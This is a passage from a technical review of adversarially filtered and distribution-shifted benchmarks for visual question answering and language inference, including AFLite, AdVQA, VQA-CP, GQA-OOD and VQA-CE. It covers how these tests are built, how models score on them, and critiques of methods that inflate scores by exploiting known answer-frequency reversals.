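3. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the features of one part and let it predict the answers in the other.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right. If 20 classifiers predict an item and 18 are right, it scores 0.9.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only if they reach a set threshold.
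6. Repeat from step 3 until too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

The method assumes that if a simple classifier can predict an answer, a superficial pattern in the data probably gives it away. Le Bras and colleagues tested this on artificial data made of points in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. They added features that gave away the label to 75% of the points, which let a linear classifier solve the task. After AFLite removed most of those points, the task was hard again for the linear classifier, but a more flexible one could still solve it.

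Results on real data are more mixed. SNLI is a text dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Filtering lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a large text model, from 92.6% to 62.6%. It also shrank the training set, but training on a random subset of the same size lowered accuracy by only about four points. The accuracy of a version of RoBERTa that read only the second sentence fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed many items that a model could solve without comparing the sentences.

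Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons. The filter uses features from a model already trained on the task, so it cannot distinguish items the model understood from items whose answers are predictable because of dataset bias.

Filtering with AFLite also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best image classifier fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, compared with 78.8% when it was trained on a random subset of the same size. AFLite removed many pictures of butterflies and birds in typical poses and kept more varied ones. Recognising a butterfly in its usual pose is still part of recognising butterflies, so the lower figure describes performance on unusual pictures better than performance on the whole task.

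The score also depends on which model supplies the features used for filtering. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on SNLI when the features came from an older and weaker model, 71.4% when they came from BERT, and 62.6% when they came from RoBERTa itself. These scores alone don't show whether RoBERTa's features made a better filter or whether RoBERTa scored lowest because the examples were selected using its own features.

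### Rankings and the model used as the filter

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried to separate these two effects. They used each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the filter for four text datasets. They changed AFLite to train its classifiers only on training items and then apply them to the test items. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered test set.

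Stronger filters lowered nearly every model's score. On MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The effect was smaller on two multiple-choice datasets, where most models still scored well above chance.

There was also an extra penalty for the model used as the filter. Almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when its own pretrained version had chosen the items, except the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. No model rose. The ranked model and the filter were trained separately, so the penalty extended beyond a single trained model. In AdVQA, by contrast, the retrained copy did about as well as other architectures.

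Rankings also changed from one filter to another, even when the filter was unrelated to the models being compared. Phang and colleagues suggest that luck may explain some of these changes, because when hard items push every model close to chance, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Luck is a less likely explanation for AdVQA. With 23,399 test questions, the standard error of a score near 27 is only about 0.3 points, and retraining most models changed their scores by less than half a point. Yet UniT, which trailed UNITER-Large by nine points on VQA v2, beat it on AdVQA by 28.15 to 26.94. The order may still depend on the choice of MoViE+MCAN as the target, which could only be tested by collecting a second set of questions against another model.

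Five people labelled each SNLI and MNLI test item, and stronger filters also kept more of the items on which they disagreed. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy against a majority label does not distinguish between these cases. AdVQA largely avoids this problem because people checked every question and agreed on the answers more often than in VQA v2.

Phang and colleagues also examined questions that people wrote to fool text models. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, workers had attacked RoBERTa-Large, which then scored well below chance, while most other models scored around chance. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because there are so few datasets of this kind. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and never to use the attacked model to measure how hard a test is. For AdVQA, this means reporting the other models' scores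 of 25 to 29 and leaving out the attacked model's 10.33.

A hard question is not always a useful one for comparing models. Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026), in *AUDITA*, study question answering about sound recordings with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of a question separately from how well it distinguishes strong from weak answerers. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

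1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination. If a is close to zero, strong and weak answerers do about equally well. Kabir and colleagues found that recordings with overlapping sounds often produced questions with high difficulty and low discrimination. They were not studying selection by model failure, but the distinction applies to it. Keeping a model's failures favours questions with a high b and does nothing to ensure a high a.

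### The reply from Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues published their paper in the same month as Bowman and Dahl. They anticipated several of the same objections, though they weren't replying directly. They defended adversarial collection by arguing that systems in critical settings must handle the worst case, which ordinary test data rarely contain.

If a test depends too heavily on the attacked model, they propose attacking a group of models with different architectures and several random seeds. They concede that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet, and think current models can reasonably stand in for them only if they are already fairly good at the task. They recommend guarding against lost coverage by also testing on every earlier round and on good ordinary test sets, and by combining adversarial data with naturally collected data.

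AdVQA followed little of this advice. Its workers wrote questions to fool one model, trained with one seed, and its test set excludes every question the model answered correctly. However, Sheng and colleagues also reported VQA v2 scores, which restore some of the missing coverage.

AVQA came closer, since its workers attacked one of three models, chosen at random. On its test set, those three average 19.6, only slightly below the 20.2 average of the four models that nobody attacked. This fits the prediction that using several targets spreads the effect of selection. However, workers in the later rounds attacked retrained versions, so the versions compared here were often not the ones that had failed. Two of the other four models, the VILLA models, are also closely related to UNITER, one of the targets, and may share many of its errors.

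## Changing which answers are common between training and test

Part of the drop on AdVQA and AVQA comes from keeping questions that models had already answered incorrectly. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, by Agrawal and colleagues, introduced a harder test called VQA-CP ("changing priors"), which re-divides ordinary VQA questions so that answers common after certain opening words in training are rare or missing after the same words in the test. VQA-CP has one version for each edition of the VQA dataset. No model was used to choose the questions, so a low score can't be a side effect of keeping a model's failures.

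### How VQA-CP divides the questions

Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped those that open with the same few words and have the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but if the dog is black, its question goes into a different group. They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set.

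A random assignment might leave the test set full of words that never occur in training, and failing on an unknown word is weak evidence that a model relies on priors. The program therefore puts one group at a time in the test set, finds which of its words are not yet in the training set, and adds to the training set the unassigned group that contains the most of these words. Once the test set has about a third of the questions, the remaining groups go to training. In version 2, this leaves about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. About 99% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions.

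Suppose the "white" group goes into the training set and the "black" group into the test set. In training, "white" is often the right answer to questions that begin "What color is the", and "black" never is, although black objects can still appear with questions that begin differently. When the test shows a black dog, a model that relies on the usual answer will wrongly output "white". Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model answering for the right reasons, by finding the dog and recognising its colour, should still output "black".

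The training set has about 121,000 photographs and the test set about 98,000. The total is more than the number of photographs in the whole VQA collection, so some must appear in both sets with different questions.

### How far the scores fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained one copy of each model on VQA v2 and another on VQA-CP v2, then tested each copy on its own dataset's test questions. Each pair of scores below lists VQA v2 first and VQA-CP v2 second.

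| Model | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.06 → 8.76 | 64.42 → 19.36 | 26.95 → 11.70 | 8.76 → 2.39 |
| Blind model | 43.01 → 15.95 | 67.95 → 35.09 | 30.97 → 11.63 | 27.20 → 7.11 |
| Same model with the picture | 51.61 → 19.73 | 73.06 → 34.25 | 34.41 → 11.39 | 39.85 → 14.41 |
| NMN | 51.62 → 27.47 | 73.38 → 38.94 | 33.23 → 11.92 | 39.93 → 25.72 |
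| SAN | 52.02 → 24.96 | 68.89 → 38.35 | 34.55 → 11.14 | 43.80 → 21.74 |
| MCB | 59.71 → 36.33 | 77.91 → 41.01 | 37.47 → 11.96 | 51.76 → 40.57 |

NMN assembles a network for each question out of reusable parts, SAN gives more weight to image regions that seem relevant to the question, and MCB won the 2016 VQA challenge. All three lost more than 20 points. The rule in the first row should score zero on VQA-CP, because its answer is never the main answer to a test question with those opening words. It scores 8.76 only because annotators disagree and minority answers earn partial credit.

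The yes/no scores are the best evidence of a language prior. Random guessing would score about 50%, yet every model scored between 34% and 41%. Difficulty alone would push scores towards chance. To score well below chance, a model has to favor wrong answers systematically, as it would if it answered based on how common each answer was in training.

On number questions, the models that used the picture did no better than the rule that uses only the question's opening words. MCB did much better on "other" questions, where its score fell from 51.76 to 40.57 while the blind model's dropped to 7.11. MCB must therefore have got most of its correct answers to those questions from the picture.

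A model that looks carefully but guesses when the picture is unclear will still lose some points when the answer frequencies change, so the claim that a grounded model shouldn't suffer is a little too strong. For example, if a plate is in deep shadow and nearly every plate in training was white, "white" is a sensible guess, but it will be wrong more often if fewer plates in the test set are white.

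### Methods made for the split

Researchers soon began designing methods to raise VQA-CP scores, starting with Agrawal and colleagues. Their model, GVQA, separates what the picture shows from what kind of answer the question calls for. Given "What color is the dog?", one part receives the question without its opening words, finds the dog and lists concepts such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another part uses the whole question to predict that the answer should be a colour, and a final part outputs "black". For yes/no questions, GVQA checks whether the picture contains what the question mentions.

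*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) lists GVQA's score on VQA-CP v2 as 31.30, about six points above SAN, the model GVQA extends. Almost all of that gain comes from yes/no questions, on which GVQA scores 57.99 and SAN scores 38.35. On "other" questions, GVQA leads by less than half a point.

Teney and colleagues found the same pattern in many later methods and traced it to three practices.

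The most basic problem is that researchers knew how Agrawal and colleagues had built the test. For each question opening, the distribution of answers is roughly inverted between training and test, so answers that are common in one are rare in the other. This is clearest for yes/no questions, which have only two main answers. If most training questions with a certain opening have the answer "yes", most test questions with that opening have the answer "no". A method can therefore gain points by avoiding answers that were common in training.

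Several methods did this by training a second model on the questions alone and pushing the main model away from the second model's predictions. Some used the questions' opening words directly, and one used the labels Agrawal and colleagues had used to sort the questions. Such methods would need reworking, or would fail, if the bias came from something else, such as the objects that tend to appear together in photographs.

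VQA-CP also has no official validation set, which researchers normally use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Most teams used the test set for this. The settings that work best when answer frequencies are reversed differ greatly from those that suit the training data, so tuning on the test set inflates scores more than it would with a standard split. It can also unintentionally produce a method that relies on the reversal.

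The remaining problem is that teams usually checked whether a method still worked on ordinary questions by training a fresh copy on VQA v2 and testing that copy. The paired pictures in VQA v2 make "yes" and "no" about equally common, so a method that reverses the training frequencies has little to reverse there and does little harm. The copy trained on VQA-CP may still do badly on questions whose answers were common in training, and the check on VQA v2 won't reveal it.

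### Random answers and a penalty for random pictures

Teney and colleagues then built some deliberately useless methods to find out how many points these practices could yield.

One method looks up a question's opening words and draws an answer at random, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. If "yes" made up 80% of the training answers and "no" 20%, the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, so the method answers "no" four times out of five. It ignores answers that were very rare in training, which would otherwise get very large weights, and the only numbers it can output are 1, 2 and 3.

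Another method trains BUTD as usual, then always gives the model's second-ranked answer instead of its first.

The most realistic method adds a penalty during training. It shows the model each question twice, once with its own picture and once with a random one, and minimises

ordinary loss + λ × P(correct answer | question, random picture)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The stated aim is reasonable, because a model shouldn't be confident of an answer when the picture has nothing to do with the question. But the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one raises the others. If "yes" is usually correct in training, the penalty keeps lowering "yes" and raising "no". The model then leans towards "no" whenever the picture doesn't settle the matter, and in the VQA-CP test "no" is usually right.

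In the table, the held-out score is for the same trained model on 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues set aside from the VQA-CP training data. The last column is for a copy retrained on VQA v2.

| Method | VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| Random answers, training frequencies | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 | 31.98 |
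| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 | 27.52 |
| BUTD without its top answer | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| BUTD with penalty, λ = 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| BUTD with penalty, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

Picking answers at random, with their training frequencies inverted, beats every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, even though it ignores the picture and uses only the question's opening words. The best published scores were 72.78 on yes/no questions and 31.12 on number questions. Random picking fails on "other" questions because they have too many possible answers, and knowing that "white" is unlikely doesn't show which of the remaining answers is right.

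The model with the stronger penalty exceeds the best published overall score, 52.01, but loses more than ten points on the held-out questions. Retraining on VQA v2, the usual check, shows a loss of less than three points. Of the 16.55 points that the penalty adds on the VQA-CP test, only about 0.1 comes from "other" questions, although they make up more than half of the test.

Teney and colleagues add that a simple classifier can identify the type of answer for over 99% of questions. Someone could therefore use inverted random answers for yes/no and number questions and an ordinary model for the rest. The published scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% are number questions and 56% are "other" questions. BUTD trained only on "other" questions scores 45.96 on them, so the combination would score about

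0.29 × 83.25 + 0.15 × 49.30 + 0.56 × 45.96 ≈ 57

This would be the highest overall score in the comparison, from a system that ignores the picture on 44% of the questions.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020) proposed almost the same penalty, but as a serious method, in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*. The method raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP v2 from 41.53 to 57.59. They took the gain on number questions, from 13.64 to 29.87, as strong evidence that the model could understand pictures and questions jointly and reason about them. The inverted random answers score 49.30 on those questions, so the gain doesn't support that conclusion.

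About 15 of the 16 points that Zhu and colleagues gained come from yes/no and number questions. Accuracy on "other" questions rose less, from 48.18 to 50.03, but reversed answer frequencies can't easily explain that gain. They also report that their method slightly improves accuracy on VQA v2, from 63.48 to 63.73, but they measured this after training on VQA v2, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary accuracy the model trained on VQA-CP lost.

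### Better ways to use the test

Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful, as long as researchers test the same trained model on both kinds of question. They recommend setting aside 8,000 training questions for this and focusing on "other" questions, which are much harder to guess. They also ask researchers to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, check that the effect grows with the strength of the change, and average results over several training runs when gains are small.

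Some methods still improve test scores under these conditions. When Teney and colleagues trained BUTD on "other" questions alone, a mild penalty (λ = 4) raised its test score from 45.96 to 47.95 and lowered its held-out score from 59.14 to 56.89. Unshuffling, an earlier method by Teney and colleagues, gained 4.73 points on the test and lost only 0.76 on held-out questions. The gains are modest, but the losses on ordinary questions are much smaller than in the headline results.

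For new datasets, Teney and colleagues suggest creating several splits, with shifts of different kinds and sizes, so that a method can't succeed by exploiting one known reversal. In *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them to?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2021) also object that hand-made shifts don't reflect real-world tendencies. They propose GQA-OOD, which compares accuracy on rare and common answers.

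In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, the reviewers accepted the criticism, though one complained mainly that it came a couple of years late. They asked for significance tests and wondered whether other datasets had the same problem. One reviewer praised the random-picture penalty as a new state of the art and listed its harm to ordinary accuracy as a weakness, although Teney and colleagues had built the method to expose that harm.

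### Training models to look at random regions

Other methods train models to use the regions of the picture that people consider relevant, in order to improve grounding directly. If these methods raise VQA-CP scores because models use those regions, the gain should disappear when models are trained with the wrong regions. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this prediction on two of the methods, HINT and SCR.

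HINT uses maps of the regions that people needed to see to answer a question, while SCR can find important regions from people's written explanations. Both methods estimate how strongly each region affects the probability of an answer, then adjust the model so that the important regions affect the correct answer more than the others do.

The ordinary BUTD model scored 40.1 on the VQA-CP v2 test. Training with human-marked regions raised the score to 48.2 with HINT and 49.1 with SCR. When Shrestha and colleagues instead treated the least relevant regions as the most important, the scores were 48.0 and 49.2. Random regions gave 48.1 and 49.1, and redrawing them on every pass through the data made almost no difference. Each score is an average over five runs, and the differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant.

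Shrestha and colleagues also found that a variant using human-marked regions and one using irrelevant or random regions were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

"A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA" concludes that HINT and SCR work by making the model fit its training data less closely, which weakens the language prior. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 to between 69.6 and 75.9. The paper tests this explanation by training BUTD with an extra loss that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. This loss can't teach a model where to look, but applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised the VQA-CP score to 48.9, about as much as HINT or SCR did.

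HINT improves mostly on yes/no questions, which fits this account. In the scores that Zhu and colleagues list, it raises yes/no accuracy from 42.27 to 70.04 but "other" accuracy only from 46.05 to 46.31. Weakening a tendency to answer "yes" is enough to produce most of that gain.

Models trained with human-marked regions relied on relevant regions more often than models trained with irrelevant or random ones. But 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's still depended most on a region outside the three most relevant. The experiment shows that VQA-CP accuracy is a poor measure of whether a grounding method worked, but leaves open whether better grounding could help under better conditions.

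### The replies of 2024

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that visual grounding methods had been studied under bad conditions. BUTD and similar models work from a list of objects that a separate program has detected in the photograph, not from the photograph itself. If a question is about a cow and the detector has labelled the cow a horse, no training method can ground the answer correctly. They checked this on questions from GQA, which come with detailed lists of what each picture contains. Only 30% of the training questions and about a quarter of the test questions had all the relevant objects in the model's input.

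The markings were often wrong too. Earlier studies had marked a detected object as relevant whenever its position overlapped the relevant region, even if the detector had labeled it as something else. They marked an average of 5.4 objects per training question, of which only 2.6 matched in content as well as position.

To correct this, Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training input, fixed the wrong labels and marked only objects that truly matched. They then tested BUTD on a version of GQA re-divided like VQA-CP. Under the usual conditions, three of four grounding methods lowered accuracy on the shifted test and the fourth raised it by less than a point. When they corrected the training input and counted only test questions with complete object lists, all four methods raised accuracy. HINT and SCR added less than two points to a baseline of 62.54, while the newer VisFIS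 added 6.3.

The reply shows that grounding can improve accuracy when the relevant object is in the input, but it gives less support for HINT and SCR. With correctly marked objects, HINT scored only 0.7 points higher and SCR only 0.4 points higher than with objects marked by position alone, a method that introduces errors.

Reich and Schultz also found no consistent benefit on a small re-divided set of the original VQA questions. They attribute this partly to the data, because COCO's annotations name only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and the questions often need common sense. The result is still a reason for caution, because VQA-CP also consists of original VQA questions.

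Their second paper of the year turns from the methods to the tests. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), they treat grounding and reasoning as separate requirements, since a model can look at the right object and still draw the wrong conclusion. If a test truly requires both, then

correct answer → correct reasoning and correct grounding

and almost no correct answers should come from badly grounded models. They checked this on about 15,000 VQA-CP v2 test questions for which people had marked the relevant regions. BUTD answered about half of them correctly, by a count that seems to treat partly correct answers as correct. About 72% of its correct answers were badly grounded, as were 78% of LXMERT's. These shares depend on human-made heat maps that Reich and Schultz themselves consider hard to match to objects, so they are approximate. Even with a generous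 allowance for error, many answers on VQA-CP don't require the model to use the relevant object.

The proposed test, GQA-AUG, keeps a question and changes the relevant object. If the question asks which animal is in the picture and the answer is "cat", the program replaces the cat in the model's input with a dog or a bird, so the correct answer should change. BUTD got only 16.27% of the changed items right, and badly grounded correct answers made up just 3.7% of all items. After BUTD was trained on corrected object lists, its accuracy rose to 64.36%, and the share of badly grounded correct answers was still low. The answer frequencies in training stayed the same, so reversing a prior can't explain the improvement. However, the program edits a list of object descriptions and not the photograph, so the test measures grounding in that list and gives little evidence about whether a model can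 recognize what is in an image.

### What a high or low score can show

Ordinary models do badly on VQA-CP even if all of this criticism is right. Comparing held-out questions with test questions gives better evidence of this than the original comparison, because the held-out questions come from the same training data and the same trained model answers both sets. BUTD scored 79.45 on held-out yes/no questions and 42.98 on those in the test set. Its score fell from 49.59 to 12.18 on number questions and from 55.66 to 43.95 on "other" questions.

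A low score on a test set whose common answers differ from those in training is good evidence that a model relied on answer frequencies in its training data. This makes the model brittle, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason. Training rewarded the shortcut, and the same architecture might have learned something better from other data. On number questions, the shortcut may also have hidden poor counting, which lowers the score once "2" is no longer the usual answer.

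A high overall score shows very little by itself, because random answers can produce most of it. The score on "other" questions is more informative, particularly if the same model keeps its accuracy on held-out questions. Even then, a claim about grounding needs a separate measurement, given the results on badly grounded answers.

### How recent papers use VQA-CP

Some researchers still use VQA-CP as a main benchmark. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) evaluates a new method, built on the 2018 model BUTD, on both versions and describes them as the main datasets for studying bias. It also reports scores on the standard VQA datasets, but these are weak evidence of ordinary accuracy if the model was retrained to get them.

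The original interpretation is also still in use. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text, states that drops on VQA-CP "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning". That claim is too strong, because a drop also includes reasonable guesses about unclear pictures, and a small drop may only mean that a method has reversed the prior.

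*VTK-Bench* (2026) and *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) both cite VQA-CP as an earlier way of exposing language priors, but they use other tests. The Polish paper also mentions a medical dataset from 2023 that researchers re-divided in the same way. Its own experiments compare how well models perform with the answer choices, the question and the image, separately and together.

One reason for the change is that VQA-CP only works if the model learns its answer frequencies from the VQA-CP training set. Li and colleagues had already objected in 2021 that the strongest models used the VQA v2 validation questions, which supply part of the VQA-CP test, for training or tuning. Undisclosed training data make the problem worse, since test designers need to know the answer frequencies in the training data to reverse them.

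*Seeing is Believing* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring each model's prior directly. It asks a multiple-choice question without the picture and records the model's answer, then adds a picture that makes that answer wrong and counts how often the model still gives it. The test needs no training set or new data split, and because the prior differs from model to model, a method can't exploit one fixed reversal of which answers are common.

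## Scoring models on rare answers and on exceptions to simple rules

VQA-CP needs its own training set, and a method can score well on it by reversing that set's answer frequencies. GQA-OOD and VQA-CE instead keep the training data unchanged and pick out the questions in an ordinary test set on which a shortcut would fail. Researchers can then score an already trained model separately on the ordinary and the unusual questions. GQA-OOD selects questions whose answer is rare for that kind of question, and VQA-CE selects exceptions to simple rules that link words and objects to answers.

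### How GQA-OOD finds rare answers

*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them to?*, by Kervadec and colleagues, introduced GQA-OOD, which is built from GQA. A program wrote GQA's questions from lists of what each picture contains, so every question is labelled with its type and subject. GQA-OOD uses these labels to group the questions, so questions about the colour of roses form one group and questions about the colour of violets another. "Red" can therefore be a common answer in one group and a rare one in the other, whereas VQA-CP would put both kinds of question under "What color is the".

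GQA's validation set has about 132,000 questions in 37,000 groups. Kervadec and colleagues keep only the groups with lopsided answers, which they identify by normalised entropy:

e / log(d), where e = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the group's questions that have answer i, and d is the number of different answers. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer's share approaches 100%. A group is kept if its value is below 0.9. For example, a yes/no group split 60 to 40 has a value of 0.97 and is excluded, while one split 70 to 30 has a value of 0.88 and is kept.

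Within each remaining group, an answer is rare if it has at most 1.2 times the group's average number of questions per answer. Suppose a group has 20 questions about the colour of roses, and the answer is "red" for 12, "pink" for 4, "white" for 3 and "yellow" for 1. With natural logarithms, e is 1.06 and log(4) is 1.39, so the normalised entropy is 0.77 and the group stays. The average is five questions per answer and the cut-off is six, so "pink", "white" and "yellow" are rare and "red" is common. A model that always answers "red" scores 60% overall and 100% on common answers, but its accuracy on rare answers, called tail accuracy, is 0%.

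The definition of "rare" is broad here, since an answer that is correct for six of the 20 questions would still count as rare. Questions with rare answers make up 1,063 of the 2,796 questions in the GQA-OOD test set (38%).

### Scores on rare and common answers

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three rows show BUTD trained with methods meant to reduce language priors.

| Model | All | Common answers | Rare answers |
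|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | 21.6 | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| LSTM, a blind model | 30.7 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| BUTD | 46.4 | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| MCAN | 50.8 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| BAN4 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 47.2 |
| MMN | 52.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| LXMERT | 54.6 | 57.7 | 49.8 |
| BUTD with RUBi | 38.8 | 40.8 | 35.7 |
| BUTD with LM | 34.5 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| BUTD with BP | 33.1 | 34.5 | 30.8 |

Kervadec and colleagues conclude that models fail "dramatically" on rare combinations. The five models that use the picture do worse on rare answers, but only by five to eight points. With about 1,000 rare-answer questions, each model's score on them has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gaps are probably real but their exact sizes are uncertain. They also argue that MMN does worse than LXMERT on rare answers, although both score 59.6 on GQA as a whole, but a difference of 1.8 points is weak evidence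 for this.

LXMERT's drop from 59.6 on GQA to 49.8 on rare answers also has two parts. The model loses about five points when the test is restricted to lopsided groups, with rare and common answers still scored together. These groups contain more open questions, such as those about colours, because questions with only two possible answers are easier to balance. Only the other five points or so are lost because the answers are rare within their groups.

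To check that tail accuracy responds to bias, Kervadec and colleagues trained BUTD on both the usual version of GQA, in which the dataset's makers had evened out the answers, and the raw, more lopsided data. The raw set is ten times larger, so they divided it into ten parts and averaged the results. Training on the raw data lowered total accuracy from 60.7 to 59.8, a relative loss of 1.4%. Tail accuracy fell by 7.7%, and by 12.9% and 25.7% under two stricter definitions of "rare".

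The relative figures make the effect look steeper than it is, because accuracy is already low on the rarest answers. In points, the losses are 0.9 for total accuracy and 3.5, 4.3 and 6.3 for tail accuracy. Still, the experiment changes only the training data, and the resulting loss barely shows in total accuracy. That is a good reason to use tail accuracy when comparing two versions of a model, but the experiment can't show how much of LXMERT's gap comes from bias.

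On 25% of the validation questions with rare answers, LXMERT instead gave one of the group's common answers, and the share rose to 42% for the rarest answers. Errors in perceiving the image would not obviously favour common answers on their own, although sensible guesses about an unclear image would.

None of the three bias-reduction methods raised tail accuracy, and all three lowered accuracy on common answers by at least eight points. RUBi uses a question-only model to weaken the prior during training, BP uses answer frequencies counted from the training data, and LM adjusts how strongly those frequencies count for each question. LM has a smaller accuracy gap between common and rare answers than BUTD (3.7 points compared with 7.0) because it made the model worse at common answers. A small gap therefore indicates robustness only if tail accuracy also holds up. LM had the best VQA-CP score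 of these methods, 52.0.

Kervadec and colleagues go further and treat a correct rare answer as a sign that the model reasoned, and a common answer given in place of a rare one as a sign of bias. By this measure, LXMERT seems to reason on yes/no questions and questions that offer a choice, and to rely on bias more often on open questions. But recognising that a rose is blue doesn't require combining facts, so a correct rare answer is evidence only that the model didn't just follow the answer frequencies.

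### Mining rules from the training data

A prior about the colour of roses depends only on the question, but a shortcut can also use the picture. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for both kinds of shortcut in VQA v2. They reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects a detection program found in the photograph, and the answer. The list ignores word order and object positions, so no rule built from it can capture what the question means.

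A search program then found combinations that occur together at least about eight times. Each combination that includes an answer becomes a rule, such as

"what" + "sport" + a racket in the picture → "tennis"

The rule's support is the number of examples that contain everything to the left of the arrow. Its confidence is the share of those examples for which the answer on the right is correct. The tennis rule has a support of 667 in the training data and a confidence of 98.05%. In the validation data, it matches 291 questions and answers 288 of them correctly. In one exception, the question is which sport the field in the background is for. The picture contains a racket, but the answer is "soccer".

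Dancette and colleagues discarded rules with a confidence below 30%. If two rules had the same conditions but different answers, they kept the more confident one. They also dropped any rule that added conditions to a shorter one without improving its confidence. For example, if "is" and "there" predict "yes" with 70% confidence, a rule that adds "cat" and reaches only 60% would be dropped.

About 1.12 million rules remained, more than the 413,000 training examples, because many rules overlap. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and about 90% use both. For nearly 92% of examples, the most confident matching rule also combines words and objects. VQA-CP changes only how answers correlate with the opening words of questions, so it does not test for many of these rules.

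VQA-CE consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. At least one rule gives the right answer for another 147,681 questions, which Dancette and colleagues call easy. No rule matches the remaining 3,375.

### Scores on the exceptions

Dancette and colleagues trained all the models below on the ordinary VQA v2 training set. The answers in the first row come from a vote among the rules, with each rule weighted by its confidence.

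| Model | All validation questions | Exceptions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules, by vote | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 |
| Picture only | 23.70 | 1.58 | 33.58 |
| Question only | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 |
| SAN | 55.61 | 26.64 | 68.45 |
| BUTD | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |
| BUTD with RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 |
| BUTD with LMH and RMFE | 60.96 | 33.14 | 73.32 |
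| BUTD with ESR | 62.96 | 33.26 | 76.18 |
| BUTD with LMH | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 |
| BUTD with LfF | 63.57 | 34.27 | 76.60 |
| BUTD with LMH and CSS | 53.55 | 34.36 | 62.08 |
| BUTD with random pictures | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 |

The four full models score 41 to 45 points lower on exceptions than on easy questions. Shortcuts don't explain all of this gap. Most yes/no questions fall in the easy set, while questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" are mostly exceptions and are harder for models anyway. An answer that occurs fewer than about eight times in the training data can't have a rule, so a matched question with such an answer is automatically an exception. Selecting questions that the rules get wrong also collects difficult ones, just as AdVQA does by selecting questions that a VQA model gets wrong.

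BLOCK combines the question and the picture in a more complex way than BUTD and scores slightly higher overall. The gain comes entirely from the easy questions, and its score on exceptions is a point lower. From the overall score alone, BLOCK would look like an improvement, but it may just have learned the co-occurrences better. ViLBERT, which was first trained on a large collection of captioned pictures, scores higher than both on the easy questions and on the exceptions.

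Six of the seven bias-reduction methods raise BUTD's score on VQA-CP, by between 4 and 19 points. On VQA-CE, their effects range from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.5. The largest gain comes from the random-picture penalty that Teney and colleagues devised as a warning. LMH with CSS raises the score on the exceptions by almost as much, but lowers it on the easy questions by nearly 15 points.

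### When a rule and a model make the same mistake

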